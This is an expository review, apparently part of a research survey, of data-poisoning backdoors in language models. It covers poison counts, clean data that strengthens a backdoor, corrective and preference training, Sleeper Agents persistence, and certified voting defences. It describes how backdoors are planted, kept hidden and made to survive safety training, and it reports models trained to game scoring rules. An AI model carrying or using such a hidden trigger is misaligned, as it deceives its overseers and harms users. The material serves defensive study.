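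A more serious problem is that the required poison count was also nearly constant when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models of fixed size. With *d* fixed, the heuristic predicts that a hundred times more data requires a hundred times more poison. Growing capacity can't explain the fine-tuning results, though it could still partly explain the pretraining results.

### Spare capacity

A model may not need growing capacity to learn a backdoor if it has some to spare. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a version of this for classifiers that minimize training error. In their setting, the attacker takes examples from one category, adds a trigger that does not change the right answer, labels them as the other category, and puts them in the training set.

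In a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word, for example, the weight of a word that never appears in clean email has no effect on clean errors, so training can set it to whatever fits the poison. Manoj and Blum call the general version of this freedom memorization capacity. It is the number of separate sets of inputs, none of which matter for clean data, that a family of classifiers can label in any way while still agreeing with the correct classifier on clean data. A successful backdoor of the kind they study exists exactly when this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker.

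Memorization capacity depends on the data as well as the model. If a linear classifier has *d* dimensions and the clean data occupy only *s* of them, its memorization capacity is at least *d* − *s*. If the clean data fill a convex region and inputs can't fall outside it, the capacity of the linear classifiers that Manoj and Blum consider is zero. The spam filter is safe from this attack only if its memorization capacity on its clean data is zero.

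Manoj and Blum also give a number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack. Leaving out a constant, it is

(*V* + log(1/δ))/*a*,

where *V* is the VC dimension, *a* is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker tolerates failure, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear. The argument has two steps:

1. Some classifier in the family fits both the clean data and the poison without error, so training that minimises errors will return one that does.
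2. That classifier has fitted every poisoned example. If there are enough of them, standard learning theory implies that it will also give the attacker's label to most new inputs with the trigger.

More clean data doesn't make the poison harder to fit. Four years before the large pretraining experiments, Manoj and Blum proved that the attack can work even when the poison is a vanishing share of the training set, provided there are enough poisoned examples. Their result also shows a weakness in the argument for dilution, which relies on the poison's falling weight in the average loss. Even a tiny weight can determine the outcome if nothing in the clean data counteracts it.

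The theorem does not explain why the count is as low as 250. The poison count it proves sufficient grows with *V*, and for a model with billions of parameters it would probably be far larger than an attacker needs in practice. The theorem also concerns classifiers with two categories and zero training error, whereas a language model never predicts its training text perfectly. The independence from clean data carries over most naturally to language models, but only by analogy.

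Manoj and Blum show that a different learner can change the result. Suppose a trigger moves each input by no more than the margin, the distance between the clean data and the classifier's boundary. A linear learner required to keep this margin can't fit a training set that contains enough poison, so its failure to fit is a sign that something is wrong.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models with more capacity to memorise are easier to poison. Gao and colleagues attacked four kinds of model on real data, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to convolutional networks, and found that those with high accuracy on clean data tended to be more vulnerable. Two common ways of restraining a model during training did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that memorisation may be responsible, but their attacks targeted particular test inputs and did not use triggers.

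### Trading poison for a stronger trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, set out to explain the near-constant count with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They consider two categories of data, each forming a normally distributed cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction ε of one category, shifts those points by a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the other category's label. The direction is the trigger and α is its strength. (Since ε is a share of one category, the share of the whole dataset is half as large, which does not affect the results below.)

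They compare a linear classifier with a small model that can also learn a quadratic feature, which responds to the square of an input's position along some direction. The linear classifier represents a network whose internal features barely change during training, and the small model represents one that learns new features from the data.

In the linear classifier, the poison tilts the decision boundary by an amount proportional to εα. A triggered input is itself displaced by α, so the total push towards the attacker's category is proportional to εα². In the model that learns a feature, the poison creates a detector for the trigger. The detector's strength is proportional to εα² and its response to a triggered input grows with α², so the push is proportional to εα⁴. Keeping the push constant as ε falls requires

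α ∝ ε^(−1/2) without feature learning, and α ∝ ε^(−1/4) with it.

An attacker with 1/100 as much poison therefore needs a trigger 10 times stronger against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the other model. In both cases the poison barely changes accuracy on clean data.

Seddik and Seddik checked the exponents on synthetic data and three image datasets and found close agreement. When the task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with 1% of one category poisoned and a fairly weak trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. A weaker trigger was also enough to backdoor a neural network when its training conditions allowed it to learn features. All these tests used poison fractions between about 1% and 36%, thousands of times higher than those in the pretraining runs.

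They present the result as a mechanism for the finding by Souly and colleagues, but a constant poison count does not follow from it. With a fixed count *k*, the fraction is *k*/*n*, so under the quarter-power rule a dataset 100 times larger requires a trigger 3.2 times as strong. If the trigger's strength is fixed, the required fraction is fixed too, and the poison count has to grow in proportion to *n*. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for larger models. The contamination fraction fell about 22-fold between their smallest and largest standard runs, for which the rule would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong. Larger models might respond to the same phrase strongly enough to make up the difference, but the theory does not show that they do.

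The disagreement with Manoj and Blum comes from how much spare capacity the model has. Normally distributed data have no outer edge, so some clean data lie in the region of the triggered inputs, though thinly. A model with a single quadratic feature can't treat those inputs specially without changing its answers elsewhere. Fitting the poison therefore worsens the fit to the clean data, and the fraction matters. The calculation also assumes unlimited data, so only fractions are meaningful. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite datasets to future work.

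### Why a few hundred documents and not one?

Even if clean data rarely competes with the poison, a single document isn't enough, and the way models train offers some reasons why. Each example in an average of *n* examples has a weight of 1/*n*, but in training by gradient steps, a document that appears once moves the parameters once, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the batch size but not on the size of the corpus. A larger corpus adds more clean steps without making the poisoned steps any smaller. If those clean steps don't change the trigger's effect, the effects of the poisoned documents add up, and the backdoor appears once the total is large enough.

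This sketch predicts a constant count, but it also predicts that the count is inversely proportional to the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate 16-fold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of examples needed fell only 4.5-fold, so the effects do not simply add up.

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but say this needs further investigation. The Pythia results that support the hypothesis would also appear if a model learned little more from many similar examples in one batch than from a few.

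Their test conditions were also far from those of a realistic attack. Each poisoned batch contained 100 to 500 poisoned sequences, or 10% to 50% of the batch, and they note that the density effect appears only with many poisoned sequences per batch. At the low densities of a realistic attack, the number of documents and the number of steps can't be told apart.

The gaps between poisoned steps also differ. In the Pythia tests, poisoned batches were at most five training steps, or about 10 million tokens, apart. In the pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents, one appeared on average every 48 million tokens in the smallest standard corpus and every billion tokens in the largest. If models forgot much between exposures, the larger corpus should have needed more poisoned documents. The required number did not noticeably rise, so either the models forgot little or something offset the forgetting.

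The most obvious possible offset is that larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger models easier to poison. The agent backdoor studied by Hu and colleagues fits that finding, but the fine-tuning results of Tan and colleagues do not.

When Souly and colleagues kept the model size fixed, the required poison count still barely changed. This suggests that no offset is needed and that clean data has little weakening effect, at least over the ranges they tested.

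The test on copies of Pythia saved at different points in training is less informative here. The poison came in one continuous block at the end, so the test can't show how much a model forgets between widely spaced poisoned documents. A direct test would keep the model, the poison count and the learning rate fixed and lengthen the gaps between poisoned documents a hundredfold, to the billion-token spacing of the largest pretraining run and beyond.

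## Does adding clean data weaken a backdoor?

So far, dilution has meant mixing clean data with the poison, so that the model trains on both throughout. Continuing to train on ordinary clean data after the last poisoned example also lowers the poisoned share of everything the model has trained on. So does training on corrective examples, which show the right response in the kind of situation where the model misbehaves. Evidence about one method doesn't carry over to the others, because a backdoor that survives any amount of mixed-in clean data may still be removed by a hundred corrective examples.

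### Clean data mixed in with the poison

In the experiments described so far, mixing in clean data had little effect on whether a backdoor formed, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where it made the backdoor much stronger. They call this homeopathic learning, after the mistaken belief in homeopathy that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. To make the poisoned examples, they told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with one particular first name, which was the trigger. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued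 number lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked them ordinary questions, such as what their favourite colour was.

A copy trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German. After training on the same 5,000 examples plus 100,000 clean number lists, it answered in German on 72.0% of prompts containing the trigger name and on none of the others. The clean data had lowered the contamination fraction from 100% to under 5%.

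Extra training time doesn't explain the rise. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, the rate stayed at 0%. Even 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data produced at most 4.0% German answers. In a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7% as they added clean data.

They also held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the fraction that was poisoned. The German rate was 0% when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% was poisoned. The exact peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs gave only 36.7% at that fraction and was highest with 35% poisoned. In both sets, the rate rose and then fell as the poisoned fraction increased.

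Homeopathic learning also occurred without a teacher model. In one experiment, 600 poisoned examples answered a request for a bird species with an archaic name from an 1838 book, and the trigger was again a user's first name. Earlier work had found that training on such answers can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona on unrelated questions. Qwen showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to triggered prompts when trained on the poison alone, and in 71.9% when 20,000 clean examples with current bird names were added. These percentages are probably too high, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 of Gemma's answers that the scoring model had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent one.

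The same thing happened in a small image classifier that reads handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. Clarke and colleagues tested whether the patch would also make the network misread 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which were correctly labelled in the training data. The network classified 9.8% of these patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

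The backdoor worked on patched digits from 0 to 4 with or without the clean images. Without them, the network also read 83.5% of unpatched digits in that range as 7, which any test would have revealed. The clean images confined the error to patched digits, much as benign examples did for the tool-use backdoor in *SilentCall*.

### Why clean data can help the poison

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. Their regression has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the user's name). Every poisoned row has both features and the trait, so the data alone can't show whether the trait goes with the task or the trigger.

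The penalty then favors a weight on the task, because a network represents the task much more strongly than a single name. A small weight on the task accounts for the trait as well as a large weight on the name would. An ordinary question contains no number list, so the trait doesn't appear even when the question includes the name. Clean rows have the task but not the trait, so adding them makes a weight on the task produce errors, and the weight moves to the trigger name.

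The effect is easy to calculate. Let *t* be the part of the trait credited to the task and *g* the part credited to the trigger, with 1 as the full trait. With *p* poisoned rows and *m* clean rows of the same kind, the fit minimises

*p*(1 − *t* − *g*)² + *mt*² + *at*² + *cg*².

The first term is the error on the poisoned rows and the second is the error on the clean rows. The last two are the penalties, with *a* much smaller than *c* because the task is the stronger feature. The solution for the trigger is

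*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *m*)).

The table uses 5,000 poisoned rows, with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration.

| Clean rows | Credited to the task (*t*) | Credited to the trigger (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The conditional contamination fraction is 100% in every row of this table because no clean example contains the trigger. It therefore can't account for a change caused by clean data that shares only the task with the poisoned data.

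Measurements inside the fine-tuned models fit the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's internal state in the direction associated with German. In a model trained only on poison, the shift was small both with the trigger name (100 units) and without it (51). In a model trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units with the name, and the shift on other prompts was almost unrelated to German.

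The formula also predicts that clean data strengthens the backdoor less when it is less similar to the poisoned task. The fuller version multiplies *m* by a similarity score between 0 and 1, and at a score of 0 the trigger's share stays at 0.03 however much clean data there is. The experiments roughly match this prediction. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the German rate was 0%. When they replaced half of 20,000 clean lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Part of that drop may come from having half as many clean number lists.

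General data sometimes had an effect. In another experiment, the poison was a set of answers that gamed a scoring rule, under a system prompt that asked for this. Qwen trained only on the poison gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt. In datasets of the same size with 20% poison, the rate was 15.7% when the clean examples were similar tasks done honestly, 9.7% when they were general instructions and 6.0% when they were mathematics problems.

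The regression model does not explain several results. It predicts that poison alone never teaches the trait, but Gemma learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The regression model also does not account for how training divides the data into batches, which mattered when poison was scarce.

### When mixing does weaken the poison

With 100,000 clean number lists, 400 poisoned examples had no effect on Qwen. The German rate was 18.0% with 500 poisoned examples, 32.7% with 650 and 70.0% with 1,500. Near the minimum number of poisoned examples needed for an effect, adding clean data weakened the backdoor. With 500 poisoned examples, the best German rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the best rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists.

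Clarke and colleagues attribute the minimum to the number of poisoned examples per batch. The effect faded when a batch of 128 contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, and smaller batches removed it entirely in the runs with 500 poisoned examples. This can't be a general rule, because the gibberish backdoor formed in pretraining runs where one poisoned document appeared every 48 million tokens or less often. Number lists that contain no German are a much fainter signal than pages of gibberish, and may need several examples in the same training step.

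Mixing in clean data also weakened poison that had no trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and it gave misaligned answers to 19% to 25% of general questions. When they added 30,000 general instruction examples, the rate was 3.4% to 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. They then kept the same clean data but added a trigger, a system prompt asking for bad behaviour, to the 1,500 poisoned examples. The model gave misaligned answers to 49% to 54% of questions with the trigger and 3.3% to 5.4% without it. An arbitrary tag also worked as a trigger when they used 6,000 poisoned examples. This fits the earlier argument that clean examples without the trigger don't compete with poisoned examples that have it.

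This experiment also points to the limits of homeopathic learning. The financial advice showed the bad behaviour openly and worked by itself, and Clarke and colleagues found no case in which it needed clean data. The striking results come from poison that has almost no effect alone, mixed with clean examples that closely resemble it. The team fine-tuned two small language models, nearly always with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The German trait didn't transfer at all when they replaced the usual optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, with a simpler one.

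Nobody has looked for the effect in pretraining, where most clean text has little in common with any particular poisoned document. But the result shows that a developer can't rule out poison in a batch of data by training a model on only that batch and finding nothing wrong.

### Clean training after the poison

A model may gradually forget a backdoor if training continues without poison. In the Pythia experiments, once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate declined slowly. They compared three combinations of poison density and frequency. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

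In the run with five fully poisoned batches followed by 995 clean ones, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Under that pattern, the steps from 100 to 1,000 lower the rate by only about as much as the steps from 10 to 100, so each further reduction of that size takes ten times as many steps.

Each Pythia step processes about 2 million tokens, so 1,700 steps cover about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the model's full pretraining. If a backdoor were planted early in pretraining, the model would then train on far more clean text than that, and the backdoor might fade further. But an attacker's documents would normally be scattered through the corpus, so some would appear near the end of training.

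Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The model soon stopped switching to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger, while its response to the real trigger faded slowly. Souly and colleagues note that poisoning early therefore helps an attacker, because later clean training makes the backdoor harder to detect.

Clean data weakened the backdoor more in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, along with the matching refusals of untriggered requests, and followed them with harmless data. After about 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used. The attack worked best when they shuffled the poisoned examples evenly through the data. The contamination fraction was the same whichever order they used, so it can't explain the difference.

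Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, where at least 100 worked well. Clean fine-tuning before the poison seems to have made the model harder to poison, and with less of it, fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. In Pythia, by contrast, the amount of clean pretraining before the poison made no difference.

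When the learning rate declined steadily towards the end of fine-tuning, as it does in many training runs, poison placed at the end largely failed because the last examples barely changed the model. A developer who knows which data is least trustworthy could use both effects by training on that data early and finishing with data from safer sources. The experiment supports this for only one model and one behaviour, and the final clean phase would have to be long.

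### Corrective examples

Souly and colleagues also tested corrective examples that target the unwanted behaviour itself. In their language-switching experiments, German answers stood in for harmful ones, so the corrective examples were questions in German with answers in English. Writing such examples requires knowing the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger.

Two backdoored copies of GPT-3.5-turbo had each been fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, of which 90 or 180 were poisoned. The backdoor formed even though this data also included more than 9,800 English questions with English answers. Further training on 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, and at least 100 brought it below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples cut the attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions.

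These results could overstate how much the backdoor had weakened. A model that has learned to answer German questions in English may avoid German in general. It would then pass a test that counts German answers even if the trigger still affected it.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more realistic evidence in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Poisoning 90 of these 4,500 examples (2%) was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests, even though the dataset still contained more than 4,400 correct refusals.

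Sanderson and colleagues then continued training on clean preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones. The pairs came from a public dataset about harmlessness, so they served as corrective examples for this backdoor. The team used either direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning guided by a separate model trained on the pairs. After either method, the attack success rate was near zero at every model size, though the DPO test used a weaker backdoor, with only 0.5% of the refusals poisoned.

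Refusals mixed in with the poison therefore failed to stop the backdoor, while later harmlessness training removed its visible effects. A plausible reason is that poisoned examples keep training the model to treat triggered requests differently, and this stops once those examples are gone. The two stages also used different training methods, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, because a later attack could bring it back. Poisoning 5% of the preference data for PPO had little effect on a model whose fine-tuning data had been clean, but it made the trigger work again in a model with the dormant backdoor. With DPO, reaching 100% attack success took 2% poison when only the preference data was poisoned, and about 1% when 0.5% of the earlier refusals had also been poisoned. An attack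 success rate near zero is therefore less reassuring when an attacker might also supply data for a later stage.

### Backdoors that lasted

The best-known evidence that backdoors can persist is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one that inserted flaws into code and one that produced a hostile phrase. Both persisted through standard safety training, more strongly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models.

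These results conflict less than they seem to. Souly and colleagues obtained their clearest removals with supervised fine-tuning on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and Hubinger and colleagues also found backdoors easiest to remove at that scale. GPT-3.5-turbo is larger, but Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small number of weights, which may have made that backdoor easier to undo. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors through fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show how well a backdoor from a few hundred pretraining documents would last.

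Later work has not settled the matter. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports as a critical finding that backdoors can be made to resist supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Of the pretraining backdoors described earlier, those that make a model produce gibberish or repeat its prompt survived clean training, as did Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests mostly did not.

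Safety training best suppressed the backdoor for harmful requests, which it teaches models to refuse. It doesn't usually cover gibberish or unwanted commands, and clean training can improve an agent's ordinary work without training it to respond differently to a trigger. But Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted even when they ran safety training on models with openly bad behaviour, so the subject matter of the training can't be the only factor.

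Corrective examples therefore have the best evidence of the three methods, but mainly for simple backdoors in small or lightly fine-tuned models, and only when the developer already knows which behaviour to correct. The evidence for clean training afterwards is good for fine-tuning in which all the poison came first, and weaker for pretraining. Mixing in clean data has worked against poison without a trigger and against very small amounts of subtle poison. For an ordinary backdoor with a rare trigger, the evidence is that mixing in clean data does little except make the model look normal when the trigger is absent.

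## Can protection be guaranteed against a fixed number of documents?

The robust-statistics theorems described earlier limit the harm that a given fraction of bad data can do. Other results provide a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction can't change unless the attacker adds or removes more than a stated number of training examples. A developer worried about 250 documents can therefore look for a certificate of 250. Such certificates exist, but most require unusual training methods, and large ones need a lot of spare clean data.

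### Many models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the standard method, DPA, for image classifiers. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any example into a number, assigns each training example to one of *S* parts. Like the learner of Hanneke and colleagues, DPA trains a separate model on each part and outputs the models' most common answer.

An added example goes into only one part, so it can affect only one of the *S* models, however extreme it is. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two. If the lead is 101 votes, 50 added examples can reduce it to one, and the answer stays the same. In general, the answer stays the same as long as the number of added or removed examples is less than about half the lead. An altered example counts as two changes, because the attacker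 removes the old version from one part and may insert the new one into another.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in turn, inserting one example would move all the later ones to different parts and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seeds.

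Unlike the guarantees of Steinhardt and colleagues and of Sever, this one assumes nothing about the clean data or the shape of the loss. It also protects individual predictions instead of an average, including predictions on inputs that contain a trigger. If the lead in the vote on such an input is large enough, the answer is the same as it would have been without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this defeats a backdoor only if the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

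*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) remove that assumption by comparing the triggered input with the untriggered one. Both frameworks limit how many training examples can change and how much the test input can change. They add randomness to training and to the input so that small changes to either have a limited effect. This approach suits a faint patch on an image better than a phrase added to a prompt, and the second framework was tested only on two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

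The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for their original method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many images could be added or removed with half of the test images still getting a correct and certified answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes withstood |
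|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of parts, because a unanimous vote has a lead of *S*. Using more parts raises that limit but leaves each model with less data. On the digits, 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each were right only half the time, but their vote was right 93% of the time and withstood over 500 changes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 raised the limit from 25 to 125 but lowered the number of changes withstood from 9 to 5, because the weaker models agreed less often.

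Certificates were much larger when the developer could trust some of the data. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change labels but not images, so every model could learn from all the images and only the labels had to be divided into parts. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote withstood 392 changed labels and was 89% accurate.

Later methods improved the vote modestly. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, cut the data into smaller pieces and gave each piece to several models, while keeping the amount of data per model the same. The proof can then use the votes of the models that share a piece. If some of them already vote for the wrong answer, the attacker gains less by poisoning that piece. This certified up to 3.05, 3.87 and 4.77 percentage points more of the test images on the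 three datasets, but required training up to 32 times as many models. The method gives no improvement when the models are unanimous, so the ceiling of half the number of parts remains.

Other methods, such as bagging, train each model on a random sample of the data. Their guarantees have a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues report that random sampling certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned images, while DPA certified over 46%.

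These methods all replace ordinary training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead aims to certify a given model and training algorithm, including against an attacker who can change a few examples arbitrarily. A developer could then keep the existing training procedure, but only if that procedure is already robust. If a model picks up a backdoor from 250 documents in ordinary pretraining, no sound method can certify the model's answers to triggered prompts against 250 poisoned documents.

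### What a certificate for 250 documents would cost

Suppose a developer splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on answers. Even if all the models would otherwise agree, 250 added documents could switch 250 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 parts to keep a majority for the original answer. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens into 501 parts would leave about 519 million per part, enough for a model with about 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

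The table repeats this calculation for other corpora mentioned earlier. Every row withstands the same 250 documents, and only if the vote is unanimous.

| Whole corpus (tokens) | Tokens in each of 501 parts | Chinchilla-optimal model for one part (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 24 million | 1.2 million |
| 260 billion | 519 million | 26 million |
| 1.4 trillion | 2.8 billion | 140 million |
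| 15 trillion | 30 billion | 1.5 billion |

The main obstacle is the quality of the small models, not computing power. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so each small model needs 1/501² as much as the large one, and all 501 together need 1/501 as much. But under the Chinchilla formula, with both exponents at about 0.35, cutting the model and its data 501-fold multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 501^0.35, or nearly nine. Voting would recover some of the lost quality, but the digit results suggest that this is much easier when there are only ten possible answers.

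Unanimity is also unrealistic for open-ended text, where many next words are reasonable. If 60% of the models choose the winning word and 20% choose the runner-up, the lead is 40% of the parts. A lead of 501 then requires 1,253 parts, which reduces each model for the 260-billion-token corpus to about 10 million parameters.

The certificate is pessimistic, however, because it assumes that one poisoned document is enough to control a model. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, even 100 were too few. If the 260 billion tokens are split into only 21 parts, each has about 12 billion tokens, the amount on which their 600-million-parameter model trained. An attacker would then need more than 100 documents in each of at least 11 parts, or more than 1,100 in total, while the certificate for 21 parts covers only 10. An attacker who couldn't predict the hash would need about 2,100 or more,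 because the documents would spread roughly evenly across the parts. These are estimates for one simple backdoor, and better-written poison might need fewer documents.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that no defence can do much better than voting, even one that avoids dividing the corpus and so might use clean data more efficiently. They propose that if the most data-efficient learner needs *m* clean examples to get a particular prediction right, any defence given *n* examples can tolerate at most on the order of *n*/*m* poisoned ones.

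For a given input, let *m* be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the most likely correct answer with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for every learner and every training set size *n*, an attacker who changes on average at most a constant times *n*/*m* examples can reduce the learner to guessing. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may add and remove examples. The conjecture applies only to learners that depend on their data, since poisoning cannot affect one that always gives the same answer.

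A voting defence comes close to this limit. If a developer splits *n* examples into *n*/*m* parts of *m* and trains a model on each, most of the models will be right about the input, and the correct answer will lead the vote by a margin proportional to *n*/*m*. The number of poisoned examples the defence can tolerate is proportional to that margin. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

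Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three settings. In the hardest, called instance memorization, each of *m* possible inputs has its own unrelated label, so a learner needs about *m* examples before it is likely to have seen a given input. As in the coin example of Chornomaz and colleagues, the attacker can concentrate on that input's share of the data, about *n*/*m* examples. In the easiest setting, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match groups to labels. In the third, the classes are normally distributed with unknown centres.

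They also give a general argument, based on the same idea as Diakonikolas and Kane's two overlapping distributions. If two possible worlds require different answers, an attacker can make them look identical by changing, on average, a share Δ of the data, where Δ is the total variation distance between the worlds (the largest difference in any event's probability). A learner needs at least on the order of 1/Δ clean examples to tell the worlds apart, so the smaller the share the attacker has to change, the more data the learner needs.

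The general conjecture remains unproved, and none of these cases resembles a neural network learning from text. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that the conjecture may overstate an attacker's power to ruin many predictions at once, because poison aimed at one input may not affect another. That objection matters less for a backdoor, where the same few documents affect every prompt containing the trigger.

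Under the conjecture, diluting poisoned documents with clean ones protects a suitably robust learner. If a prediction takes a million clean documents to learn, a defence could tolerate ten times as many poisoned documents in a corpus of ten billion as in a corpus of one billion. In ordinary training, however, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every corpus size Souly and colleagues tried. Clean data can therefore protect a model, but the developer has to use it for redundancy.

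Developers usually enlarge a corpus to give the model abilities that it couldn't learn from a smaller one. For those abilities, *m* grows with *n*, so *n*/*m* stays small however large the corpus is. But for a simple behaviour that a model would learn from a thousandth of the corpus, such as refusing an obviously harmful request, a unanimous vote by models trained on 1,000 separate parts would withstand 499 poisoned documents.

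Reducing *m* also helps. Wang and colleagues made their image models more data-efficient through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples that the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

A pretrained language model needs very little data for fine-tuning, so partition voting is more practical at that stage. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools into 500 parts of 100 examples (*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, 2026). They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on each part.

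For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the vote choose a different valid tool call. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 parts. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The certificate guarantees only that poison wouldn't change the choice, which could still be wrong.

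Running 500 models on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3, although enough processors working in parallel would remove the delay. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers of each copy, so that the copies could share the rest, responses were about six times faster. However, accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

Longer answers are harder to certify because a changed word alters the context for every later word. The simplest solution is for all the models to vote on one token, add the winner to the text, and vote again. The certificate for a passage is then the smallest certificate of any of its tokens. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but slightly different wordings split the vote and reduce the winner's lead.

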